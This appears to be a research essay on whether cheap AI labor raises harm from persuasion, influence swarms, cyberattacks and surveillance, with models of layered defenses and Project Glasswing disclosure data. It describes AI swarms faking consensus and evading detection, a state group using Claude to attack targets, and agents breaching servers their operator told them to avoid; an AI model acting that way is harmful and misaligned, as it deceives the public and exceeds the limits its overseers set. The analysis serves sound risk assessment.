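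The last experiment measured behavior by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had worked for the charity for seven years.

These effects faded a great deal. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants in the later attitude experiments, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A campaign trying to influence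 an election would have to talk to people shortly before the vote, or repeatedly.

### Getting people to talk

The participants in both sets of experiments were paid volunteers. Most stayed longer than the required two exchanges, but people scrolling on their phones haven't agreed to discuss immigration policy with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to start.

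In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. In surveys of 10,417 people, their chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. The researchers then spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to chat with the bot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Each conversation cost $3.68, including about 5 cents for the model. The researchers assume from their surveys that one conversation in 20 changes a vote, so each vote would cost $74, or $73 if the model were free.

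A second advertisement offered people a dollar to chat. It appeared to 8,253 people, of whom 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote two or more messages. If the conversation shifts each of those 73 people by 10 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the advertisement is about 0.09 points. The experiments measure the effect on people who talk, so estimating a campaign's overall effect requires averaging over everyone it tried to reach.

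Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote costs between $48 and $74 with chatbots and $100 with ordinary video advertising. Their assumptions favor chatbots. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, and used the lowest answer, 1 percent, but they assumed that a chatbot keeps its entire effect. With the experts' median answer of 14 percent, video advertising would cost about $7 a vote, far less than chatbots.

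The size of the population would also limit what chatbots could achieve. The researchers estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults, half the country's total, would produce about 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election if the votes were in the right places, but it's a small effect for an advertisement seen by so many people.

Text messages may be a cheaper way to start conversations with voters, because they arrive whether or not the recipient asked for them. American campaigns already send billions of them in each election cycle. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Recipients still have to reply, though, and the reports are evidence that campaigns use the method but provide little evidence of how many votes it changes.

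### Swarms and the appearance of agreement

The argument that scale itself is dangerous predates the first election held after ChatGPT's release. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) developed an early version after a workshop in October 2021. Later researchers cite the paper for the concerns that language models remove the limit set by the number of human workers and make the text more convincing. The DC Weekly case supports the first concern but gives little support to the second.

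Schroeder and colleagues worry about "swarms", groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal with little supervision. The agents vary their tone and adapt to the responses they get. One person could run thousands of these personas on several platforms at once.

Some of the proposed mechanisms would raise the number of views. Agents could map who talks to whom, join communities that seem receptive and win followers there. They could like each other's posts so that the platform recommends them more widely. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the one that gets the best response. Because the wording and timing of posts would vary between accounts, software that looks for copied text and synchronized activity would be less likely to catch them.

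Other mechanisms could make each view change opinions more. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, so a swarm could fake a consensus by having apparently unrelated people express the same opinion. Repetition can also help. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. Older campaigns pasted the same message everywhere, but a model can reword it for each account so that the copies look like independent opinions.

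If this works, the three factors are no longer independent. In the earlier example, every view had the same one in 10,000 chance of changing a mind. But a reader who sees ten separate people agree might be more than ten times as likely to change his mind as a reader who sees one. Producing more messages would then raise the effect of each view, and harm could grow faster than output. This is the most plausible way for propaganda to become suddenly much more effective without a new technique, since people have long faked popular support. Posts that nobody sees would still contribute nothing, because the same reader has to see several of the messages.

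The evidence that swarms would have these effects is thin. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe conditional and say that platform design and business incentives will shape them. The Russian operation they use for comparison had no detectable effect on opinions. They attribute this partly to the limits of human-run accounts and partly to the operation having other aims, such as spreading distrust. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make it hard to treat the failure as evidence against the theory. Readers might also learn to ignore apparent agreement once they know how little it costs to fake, although that skepticism could also make them distrust real people.

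Two of the harms they describe need very little of the public's attention. One is harassment. A swarm that sends thousands of abusive messages to a journalist only has to reach that journalist, and it succeeds if the journalist gives up public life. The victim's limited attention helps the attacker, because the victim can't keep up with the messages.

The other is writing for machines. The "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, copies articles across hundreds of domains that few people visit. Schroeder and colleagues think its main target is the software that collects text for training language models. That software can process far more text than any human audience could read, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so propaganda that few people read could still reach them through a chatbot's answers. A hundredfold rise in output might therefore help such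 a campaign a lot, though how much it would change those answers depends on how developers filter their training data.

### The case that demand sets the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, think most of these fears are overblown. They argue that more supply increases consumption only if people want misinformation they can't get or if there is too little of it to go around. Neither seems true, since misinformation is already plentiful and free, and the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they stand out for strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not for better access. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which also suggests that demand matters more than supply.

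They argue that better-quality fakes would matter little, because propagandists could already improve fakes with Photoshop and often don't bother, and because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved ones. They add that reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to shift the balance between them. They also argue that the main expense in personalization is getting a message in front of someone, which better writing doesn't reduce. The advertising experiment by Chen and colleagues, published two years later, supports this.

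Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that attention is finite, so more content can't mean more viewing. That is true of all content together, but it doesn't necessarily limit a single campaign. If a feed showed posts at random, a campaign with 100 posts among a million from other people would get 0.01 percent of the views. With 10,000 posts it would get about 1 percent, nearly a hundred times as many, and everyone else would get slightly fewer. Finite attention limits a campaign only when its extra posts compete mainly with its own earlier ones, as they do when the same few followers see everything. This often happens because real feeds favor accounts that people follow and posts that they respond to. A swarm could join new communities to try to avoid this. The argument about demand is therefore stronger than the one about attention.

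Lack of demand is less of an obstacle for messages that people don't choose to see. Someone who never visits a conspiracy site may still read the comments under a newspaper article. Later evidence has also weakened one part of the 2023 argument. Its authors set aside chatbots that befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, calling the possibility entirely speculative. Gressel and colleagues have since shown that an AI agent can win a stranger's trust in a week, at least when the stranger has agreed to chat every day.

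The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, discuss the risks in Africa.

The 2024 elections were the first large test. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in eight countries in which 84 percent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Simon and Altay conclude that the large effects people had predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered much more. Schroeder and colleagues note that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in the campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Both accounts can be true, because fake content can be common without changing many votes.

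The results from 2024 are good evidence against a flood of fakes deciding elections. They are weaker evidence about conversation and swarms, which few campaigns could have used at scale then. More recent evidence is mixed. In the operations that OpenAI described in February 2026, the accounts' reach still mattered more than the writing. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect that even with AI in wide use, most people will still consume little political news and public opinion will remain hard to change durably. But *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), from Columbia SIPA's Institute of Global Politics, reports that opportunities to distribute synthetic content have expanded along with the ability to make it. If so, it is becoming less safe to assume that AI changes only the supply of synthetic content.

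### Findings that would separate the two views

Another national election probably won't settle the matter, because too many things influence the result for anyone to detect a campaign that moved opinion by a tenth of a point.

Audience data from a campaign like DC Weekly would be much more useful. If demand is the limit, a site that publishes 2.4 times as many articles should have roughly the same number of human readers, mostly the same people, whereas if scale matters, it should gain new ones. Social media companies could answer this for the fake accounts they remove by publishing how many real people saw the posts before and after the operators began using AI. Counts of removed accounts or posts measure only how much the operators produced.

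For conversation, a campaign could text a random half of a voter list with an AI that replies and the other half with an ordinary fixed message. American states record who voted, so researchers could compare turnout among everyone on the list, including the people who never answered. This would avoid the main weakness of the survey experiments. A clear rise in turnout would be bad news for the view that attention protects us, while no difference would suggest that the laboratory effects mostly disappear outside it. (Vote choice is secret, so researchers would still need surveys to measure it.)

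Researchers could test the claim about false agreement by showing two groups the same ten posts in a mock social media feed, attributed to one account for the first group and to ten unrelated people for the second. If the second group's opinions shift much more and the difference lasts for months, then running more personas makes each viewing of a post more persuasive, and the demand argument misses something important. If the groups barely differ, using a swarm instead of a single account mostly adds expense.

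## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A model that can find flaws in a program is as useful to the company that wrote it as to someone who wants to break into it. Banks can use models to spot fraud, and social media companies can use them to find fake accounts. If defenders gain as much from cheap labor as attackers do, the fourth premise is false, and attacks could become far more common without doing much more harm. Most research on this question is about computer security, where the two sides do similar work.

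### When both sides grow

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders increase their efforts equally, the change often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is the search for unknown flaws. Suppose a program contains *F* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them, and the defender finds *D* and fixes them all. If both sides search at random, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows is on average

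*A* × (*F* − *D*)/*F*

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If an attacker and a defender each find 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves the attacker with nine zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none.

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can exploit those the defender has missed. Later the defender has covered nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker can go around it. Germany did roughly this in the Second World War, when France, partly because of the cost, had not extended its Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

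Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern where the defender can eventually cover everything, but they doubt that is possible in missile defense. If 100 missiles meet 100 interceptors that each work 80 percent of the time, about 20 missiles get through. If 1,000 meet 1,000, about 200 get through. They leave phishing to later work, but a spam filter may be similar to an interceptor. If it catches a fixed share of messages, ten times as many get through when ten times as many arrive, even if the filter can process them all.

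Software may also be far from the point where defenders benefit. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that complex programs contain more flaws than it is practical to find. Programmers also keep adding new ones, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If it fixes only a share *s* of them, the attacker is left with *A* × (1 − *sD*/*F*) usable flaws:

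| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Defender fixes all | Defender fixes 80% | Defender fixes 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 88 |

If defenders fix less than half of what they find, equal growth helps the attacker all the way to the end, and better tools for finding flaws never turn the balance around. (The 12 percent is close to a real figure for open-source software, discussed below.)

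### Layers of defense against many attempts

An intruder who gets past one defense usually meets others, such as a firewall, a password prompt, restricted permissions or software that looks for unusual activity. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, works out how well such layers would protect a system if AI let attackers make enormous numbers of attempts (*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, 2026).

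Suppose a target has *n* layers, and each fails to stop an attempt with probability *p*. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability *p*^*n* when the layers are independent. With *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts, with *p*^*n* as the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

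In an invented example, each layer fails 20 percent of the time:

| Layers | 1 attempt | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 15 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.003% |

If each layer independently fails 20 percent of the time, five layers will almost always stop a single attempt but will very likely let through at least one of 10,000. Adding five more layers lowers the chance of a breach across 10,000 attempts to about 0.1 percent. The defender could get the same result by keeping five layers and cutting each one's failure rate to 4 percent.

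Lohn's main finding is that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can make up for exponential increases in attempts. In this example, each new layer divides the attacker's chance by five, so three new layers more than cancel a hundredfold rise in attempts. Weaker layers help less. In another of Lohn's examples, each layer fails 43 percent of the time, and ten layers hold the chance of a breach to 0.1 percent against five attempts. By his formula, about 25 layers would hold it there against a million attempts.

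The same arithmetic applies to the break-even value. Getting through five layers takes 3,125 attempts on average, which costs about $156,000 at $50 an attempt. At $0.50 an attempt, a breach costs about $1,600, and many more targets are worth attacking. Adding three more layers raises the cost of a breach to about $195,000, even at $0.50 an attempt.

Attackers may also adjust their effort in response to what defenders spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) presents a model in which the attacker's best response to more defensive spending is at first to work harder. Past a certain level of spending, the attacker starts to withdraw and eventually gives up. A defender whose spending stops short of that level could therefore provoke more attempts without deterring anyone. If attempts became cheaper, defenders would presumably have to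 spend more to make attackers give up.

### Identical attempts and attackers who learn

Botnets already make millions of attempts, but Lohn points out that the attempts on any one target usually all succeed or all fail, because a defense that stops one copy of a program stops the rest. In the example with five layers, 10,000 identical attempts therefore have the same 0.03 percent chance of success as a single attempt, not the 96 percent they would have if they were independent.

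AI agents could make attempts more varied, though copies of the same model will tend to have similar ideas. If 10,000 agents come up with only 100 distinct approaches, *N* is closer to 100, and the chance of a breach is about 3 percent. A lack of new ideas would limit the danger here, because a system gains little from repeating a short list of known methods against the same target.

But an agent can also learn from its failures. In Lohn's model of learning, the attacker keeps trying a layer until it breaks, and the layer then stays broken for all later attempts. The average number of failed attempts before the attacker gets through everything is

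*n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

If each layer fails 20 percent of the time, an attacker who remembers how to pass each layer will be blocked an average of 20 times before getting through five layers, and 40 times before getting through ten. Doubling the layers from five to ten therefore makes the job only twice as long for this attacker, but thousands of times longer for one who starts from scratch on every attempt.

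Good monitoring makes extra layers valuable again, because the defender's best hope against a learning attacker is to notice a failed attempt. Lohn assumes that a defender who notices one removes the attacker and repairs every broken layer. If each failed attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the attacker gets through five layers unnoticed about 36 percent of the time and ten layers about 13 percent of the time. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, those figures fall to 0.08 percent and less than one in a million.

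Lohn gives an example with 100,000 separate attackers who each learn. If a system has 15 layers of defense, each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the chance of any breach is below 5 percent. Doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer, or the chance of detection lowers the chance of a breach to roughly one in 100 million. This is encouraging for an organization with 15 good defenses and staff to watch them. If nobody is watching, a patient attacker who learns will eventually get through any number of layers in this model.

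The last model concerns speed. If intruders and defenders both become ten times faster, an intruder's chance of getting through unnoticed stays the same, although he can make ten times as many attempts. That chance changes greatly if only one side speeds up. Suppose a target has ten layers of defense, and an intruder has a 37 percent chance of getting past each one unnoticed. His chance of getting past all ten is about 1 in 22,000. If intruders become twice as fast and defenders don't, it rises to about 1 in 150.

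AI may not give attackers an advantage in speed. Lohn notes that many steps in an attack are already automated or depend on how fast a network or a human victim responds. Attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow them down by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Banks can similarly counter fraud by delaying or refusing payments.

### One target or many

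Lohn calls his models simplifications, and several of their assumptions are too kind to defenders.

Layers are rarely independent. A stolen administrator password may open the firewall, the email system and the backups at once. Suppose in the example that one attempt in 10,000 finds a shortcut past every layer. With ten layers, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds rises from 0.1 percent to 63 percent. Adding another ten layers leaves it at 63 percent, because the shortcut bypasses those too.

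Layers of defense also cost money and inconvenience people. *Defense in Depth* (2019), Lohn's earlier work on these models, compares ways to spend a fixed budget. In its example, the best choice is a modest number of medium-strength defenses. A breach becomes more likely if the defender buys more defenses by making each one weaker, or stronger defenses by buying fewer.

Some of Lohn's assumptions understate the strength of defenses, though. He assumes that every layer is equally good, which gives the weakest overall defense for a given average failure rate. He also leaves out the protection defenders get when a fix made after one attack stops other attackers too.

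The model has only one target, which is its largest omission on the question of a step change. Most criminals don't care which school or clinic they break into. Suppose there are 10,000 organizations, of which 9,000 have ten layers of defense and 1,000 have one, and each layer independently fails 20 percent of the time. A criminal who makes 10,000 independent attempts on one of the strong organizations has a 0.1 percent chance of getting in. If he instead makes ten attempts on each of the weak ones, he can expect to get into about 893 of them.

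The strong organizations could double their layers without changing that number. Giving the weak ones a few more layers would change it enormously:

| Layers at each of the 1,000 weak organizations | Breached after 1 attempt each | After 10 attempts each | After 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 893 | almost all |
| 2 | 40 | 335 | 983 |
| 3 | 8 | 77 | 552 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | 3 | 31 |

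An attacker with many targets doesn't need original methods either. Trying the same method once on each of 10,000 targets gives 10,000 chances to succeed, as the PaperCut campaign showed, whereas repeating it 10,000 times on one target counts as a single attempt. A system confined to known procedures is therefore much more dangerous to a population of targets than to any well-defended member of it.

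*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about "trailing-edge" organizations, which have old software and few security staff. It points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in defense. If only attackers invest, they gain, and no theory of equal growth applies. The fourth premise looks right for these organizations but is much weaker for a large bank or a technology company.

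### Arguments about who gains more

Lohn's formula includes two common slogans about security: "attackers need only one success" (the *N*) and "attackers must get through every defense" (the *n*). Both are true, but neither is enough to show which side has the advantage.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders control and can observe their own networks. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help.

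Cheap labor would affect some of these advantages much more than others. Defenders benefit from attacks taking time and from outnumbering attackers, but both advantages become less reliable if one person can run hundreds of agents. Attackers benefit from defenders having more bureaucracy and needing their systems to work reliably, and cheap labor doesn't remove either constraint. But AI could finally let defenders use their visibility into their own networks, since most organizations collect far more records than their staff can read.

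CNAS argues that the cost of running advanced models could hurt defenders more than attackers. An ordinary antivirus program costs almost nothing to run on another machine, but a model that has to reason for hours about each system costs money every time. To take invented numbers, a defender who pays $100 to check each of 10,000 systems spends $1 million, while an attacker can check ten of them for $1,000. The attacker may pick the wrong ten, but he can try again elsewhere, while the defender has to check all 10,000.

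This argument applies best to the newest and most expensive models. An attacker who only repeats known procedures can use a cheaper model, and a defender can use the same one to look for the same weaknesses everywhere. Defenders who use the same software can also share the cost of checking it, because one check of a popular program helps all its users. They can't share the cost of finding a forgotten server or a badly configured network, because these problems differ in every organization.

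CNAS also argues that attackers can tolerate mistakes more easily than defenders. The agents in the PaperCut campaign broke into 20 servers in countries their operator had told them to avoid, and this did him little harm. A hospital whose defensive AI shut down the wrong 20 machines might have to cancel surgeries. This argument doesn't depend on the price of models, so it may hold for longer than the one about cost. CNAS still thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far. It says it gives more space to the possibility that attackers benefit more because of the consequences, not because the evidence for it is stronger.

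Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, expects defenders to keep that advantage. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), he argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. Models learn patterns from large amounts of data, which large organizations have. Attackers need original tricks to avoid notice, and AI is poor at inventing them. He therefore distinguishes efficiency, which means doing the same work with less effort, from effectiveness, which means reliably getting the result one wants.

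One of Maschmeyer's cases is a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 to attack about 30 targets. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but the group broke into only a few of the targets. The group relied almost entirely on widely available tools, which well-equipped defenders can recognize. In the breach of Mexican government agencies, the attackers had to guide the models with more than 1,000 prompts. Maschmeyer adds that a month earlier, a group without AI had stolen over 15 times as much data from the Mexican government.

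These cases suggest that AI had not enabled attackers to do much that skilled people couldn't already do. But a low success rate is a serious problem only for an attacker who needs to break into a particular target. A criminal who fails against 27 targets out of 30 still has three victims, and cheaper attempts let him find more. Maschmeyer agrees that AI will greatly boost cybercrime and that smaller organizations without modern defenses will suffer most. His optimism is mainly about conflict between states, so his thesis is a weaker objection to the argument about known procedures than it first seems.

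His view that models are poor at deception and originality may also be going out of date. He says these limits are intrinsic to large language models, but newer models have since taken over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. That test did not establish whether they could hide from a skilled security team, which is what his argument is about.

Defensive AI can become a target. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a model in which attackers' spending on AI both improves their attacks and makes the defender's AI less effective. The second effect grows as the defender relies more on AI, so comparing attackers' and defenders' gains before either side has invested may understate what attackers gain later.

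The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* in June 2026. In it, Bliss, England and Vigna expect AI to favor attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later. Attackers can combine steps, because a single agent can look for a flaw, build an attack and try it. Defenders have to confirm that an alert is real, coordinate several teams and make changes without breaking anything. In the long run, Bliss and colleagues think defenders could use AI to check and repair their systems continuously, with a detailed view of their own networks that attackers would find hard to match.

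They don't say when that might happen, and the transition could take a long time for reasons that have little to do with AI. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* attributes slow adoption partly to security rules that reward paperwork over practical protection. It also notes that security companies have a large advantage in training defensive models because they hold data from all their clients. A small organization could benefit from that data if it can afford the product.

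### Finding a flaw and fixing it

The largest public test of defensive AI is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to let selected organizations use Claude Mythos on their own software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the company and roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before.

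Some organizations also fixed the flaws they found. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos model. Companies using a separate Anthropic product with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than its work with open-source projects largely because the companies were repairing their own code.

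Open-source software is free for anyone to use and modify, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reported the flaws to their maintainers. By May 22 it had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The figures from Anthropic (2026) for November 2 show where the work slowed down:

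| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched the flaw | 629 |

Not every report went through every stage, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside review. Maintainers were fixing more flaws but still falling further behind. The share of reports that had led to a patch rose from 6 percent in May to 12 percent, while the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

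That overstates the number of dangerous flaws left open, because some reports are wrong, some flaws are minor, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Many reports were also recent. Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes details, and it said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Still, seven months is too long for the pattern to be only an initial delay.

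The exact numbers are hard to check. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck had found a similar mismatch two months earlier (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough details for outsiders to judge its claims. Anthropic benefits if its model looks powerful, and VulnCheck benefits if customers think they need independent data, but both companies' figures show that people are finding flaws much faster than they are fixing them.

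Claude also overrated the flaws' severity. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Sorting reports by Claude's rating would therefore do little to help a maintainer decide which to handle first.

Mythos, for example, first produced five findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, concluded that only one was a real vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he later received 45 more reports. By November 6, he had analyzed 34 of them. He confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

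A volunteer with five free hours a week would need nine weeks to check 45 reports if each took an hour, which is a guess. Glasswing's reports also add to an existing load. Anthropic says maintainers were already facing a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and that some asked the company to slow down. Many of the poor reports presumably come from people who mean well or hope for a reward, but they still take time away from real flaws.

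An attacker with the same list of possible flaws as a defender has an easier job, because he can try an attack on each and keep the ones that work. He doesn't have to convince a maintainer or make sure that a repair doesn't break anything else. False alarms, which were a problem for Carlini and colleagues, therefore become a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers as models learn to test their own attacks.

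AI can also write repairs. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. That 80 percent rate is far higher than Glasswing's. The competition's organizers could test repairs against flaws they had planted, while a maintainer has to accept responsibility for code that millions of people may depend on. Glasswing's low rate probably reflects a shortage of people to review repairs more than an inability to write them.

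Different searchers also sometimes find the same flaws, which helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case that VulnCheck describes, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. If attackers using similar models would also have found these flaws, defenders fixed them first. Eighteen cases are too few to show that this happens often.

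### Getting the fix installed

A patch protects users only after they install it. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched upstream once "a patch has landed" in the project's code. None of the Glasswing figures show how many computers run the repaired version.

More discoveries can make this last step harder. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its patch numbers to keep growing. If an organization can test and install 50 patches a month but 100 arrive each month, it will have 600 waiting after a year, and attackers can use each of those patches to find a flaw. A successful search for zero-days therefore produces many n-days, which are what an attacker limited to known procedures needs.

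The danger from Glasswing itself has been small so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of those published that year, and reports that attackers had exploited only two. An organization that knew which flaws attackers would use could safely delay most patches. But attackers have exploited so few partly because building each attack took skilled labor, so the past rate may be a poor guide if that labor becomes cheap.

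Maintainers may also have less time to fix flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to move to a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to fix a flaw before somebody else finds it, but a volunteer who is already behind may miss the deadline.

Defenders have other protections besides patches. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second check at login and complete activity logs, which agencies such as the NCSC have advised for years. These are the extra layers and the monitoring in Lohn's models, and they can stop an intruder who gets in through an unpatched flaw. In the invented population, going from one layer to three reduced breaches after ten attempts from 893 to 77. An organization with no security staff still needs someone to set up those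 layers, or a supplier that turns them on by default.

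## How cheap labor can concentrate power

Governments and companies need labor to use their power. For example, a government that wants to know what its citizens are saying has to pay people to listen. If a model can do this work at almost no cost, the people giving the orders need fewer others to cooperate.

### Cooperation as a check on power

A ruler who wants to silence his critics needs people to intercept their letters, read them, file what they learn and make arrests. He has to pay these people, he can find only so many of them, and some may refuse or go to a newspaper.

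The wages of watchers and the number of people to watch protect most people from surveillance, in the way Herley described for crime. Watching someone is worthwhile only if the watcher expects to learn something worth more than the cost of watching. Watching most people would reveal too little to justify the expense, so nobody does it, even where the law would allow it.

Refusal can stop a plan that the ruler could easily afford. Suppose a secret and illegal program needs 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If software does most of the work and the program needs only ten clerks, it has a 90 percent chance of staying secret. (This is the formula for repeated attempts again, with each clerk as an attempt at exposure.)

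The example assumes that the clerks decide independently. Real rulers choose loyal staff, and frightened people tend to keep quiet together, so a large program is safer for the ruler than the formula suggests. But a ruler who needs only ten clerks can also select much more strictly for loyalty.

This requires no new technique. Secret police have long read people's communications, watched them and kept files on them. A model that does these tasks about as well as an ordinary clerk would be enough to remove part of the check on power that comes from needing people to do the work.

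### The price of following a car

American judges have already considered what happens when surveillance becomes cheap. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and monitored it for 28 days. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, but for different reasons. The majority opinion relied on the physical attachment of the device. Five justices, in two other opinions, concluded that tracking someone for so long violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though anyone on the street could have seen the car.

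Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team and several vehicles, so police did it only in unusually important cases. He gave no figures, and Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, supplied them. (The title refers to Alito's joke that in the 18th century the same surveillance would have needed a very small constable hiding in the suspect's coach.)

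They put the cost of an FBI agent at $50 an hour and assume that following a car unnoticed takes five agents in five cars. A "beeper", an older device that sends a radio signal to a pursuing car, reduces this to two agents in one car. With a GPS tracker, two agents spend an hour installing it and another hour removing it, and there is a monthly fee of about $40.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
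|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car and a beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone location data from Sprint | $30 | $0.04 |

The GPS tracker is 770 times cheaper than the five cars, almost entirely because nobody has to follow the target in person. The phone figure is the lowest of three, based on what carriers charged police in 2009. T-Mobile's price for the same period was $2,800.

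The limited number of agents mattered as much as their wages. At the time of the ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Bankston and Soltani calculate that following 3,000 cars would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, more than the 13,785 the FBI employed. If each agent worked the 50 hours a week the FBI expects, covering every shift would take about 50,000 agents.

Bankston and Soltani propose a rule for judges based on these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of the old one, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment should apply. They build on the legal scholar Harry Surden's idea that a high cost can work like a legal right, because it prevents the same conduct a law would. On this view, when technology removes the cost, a legal protection should replace it.

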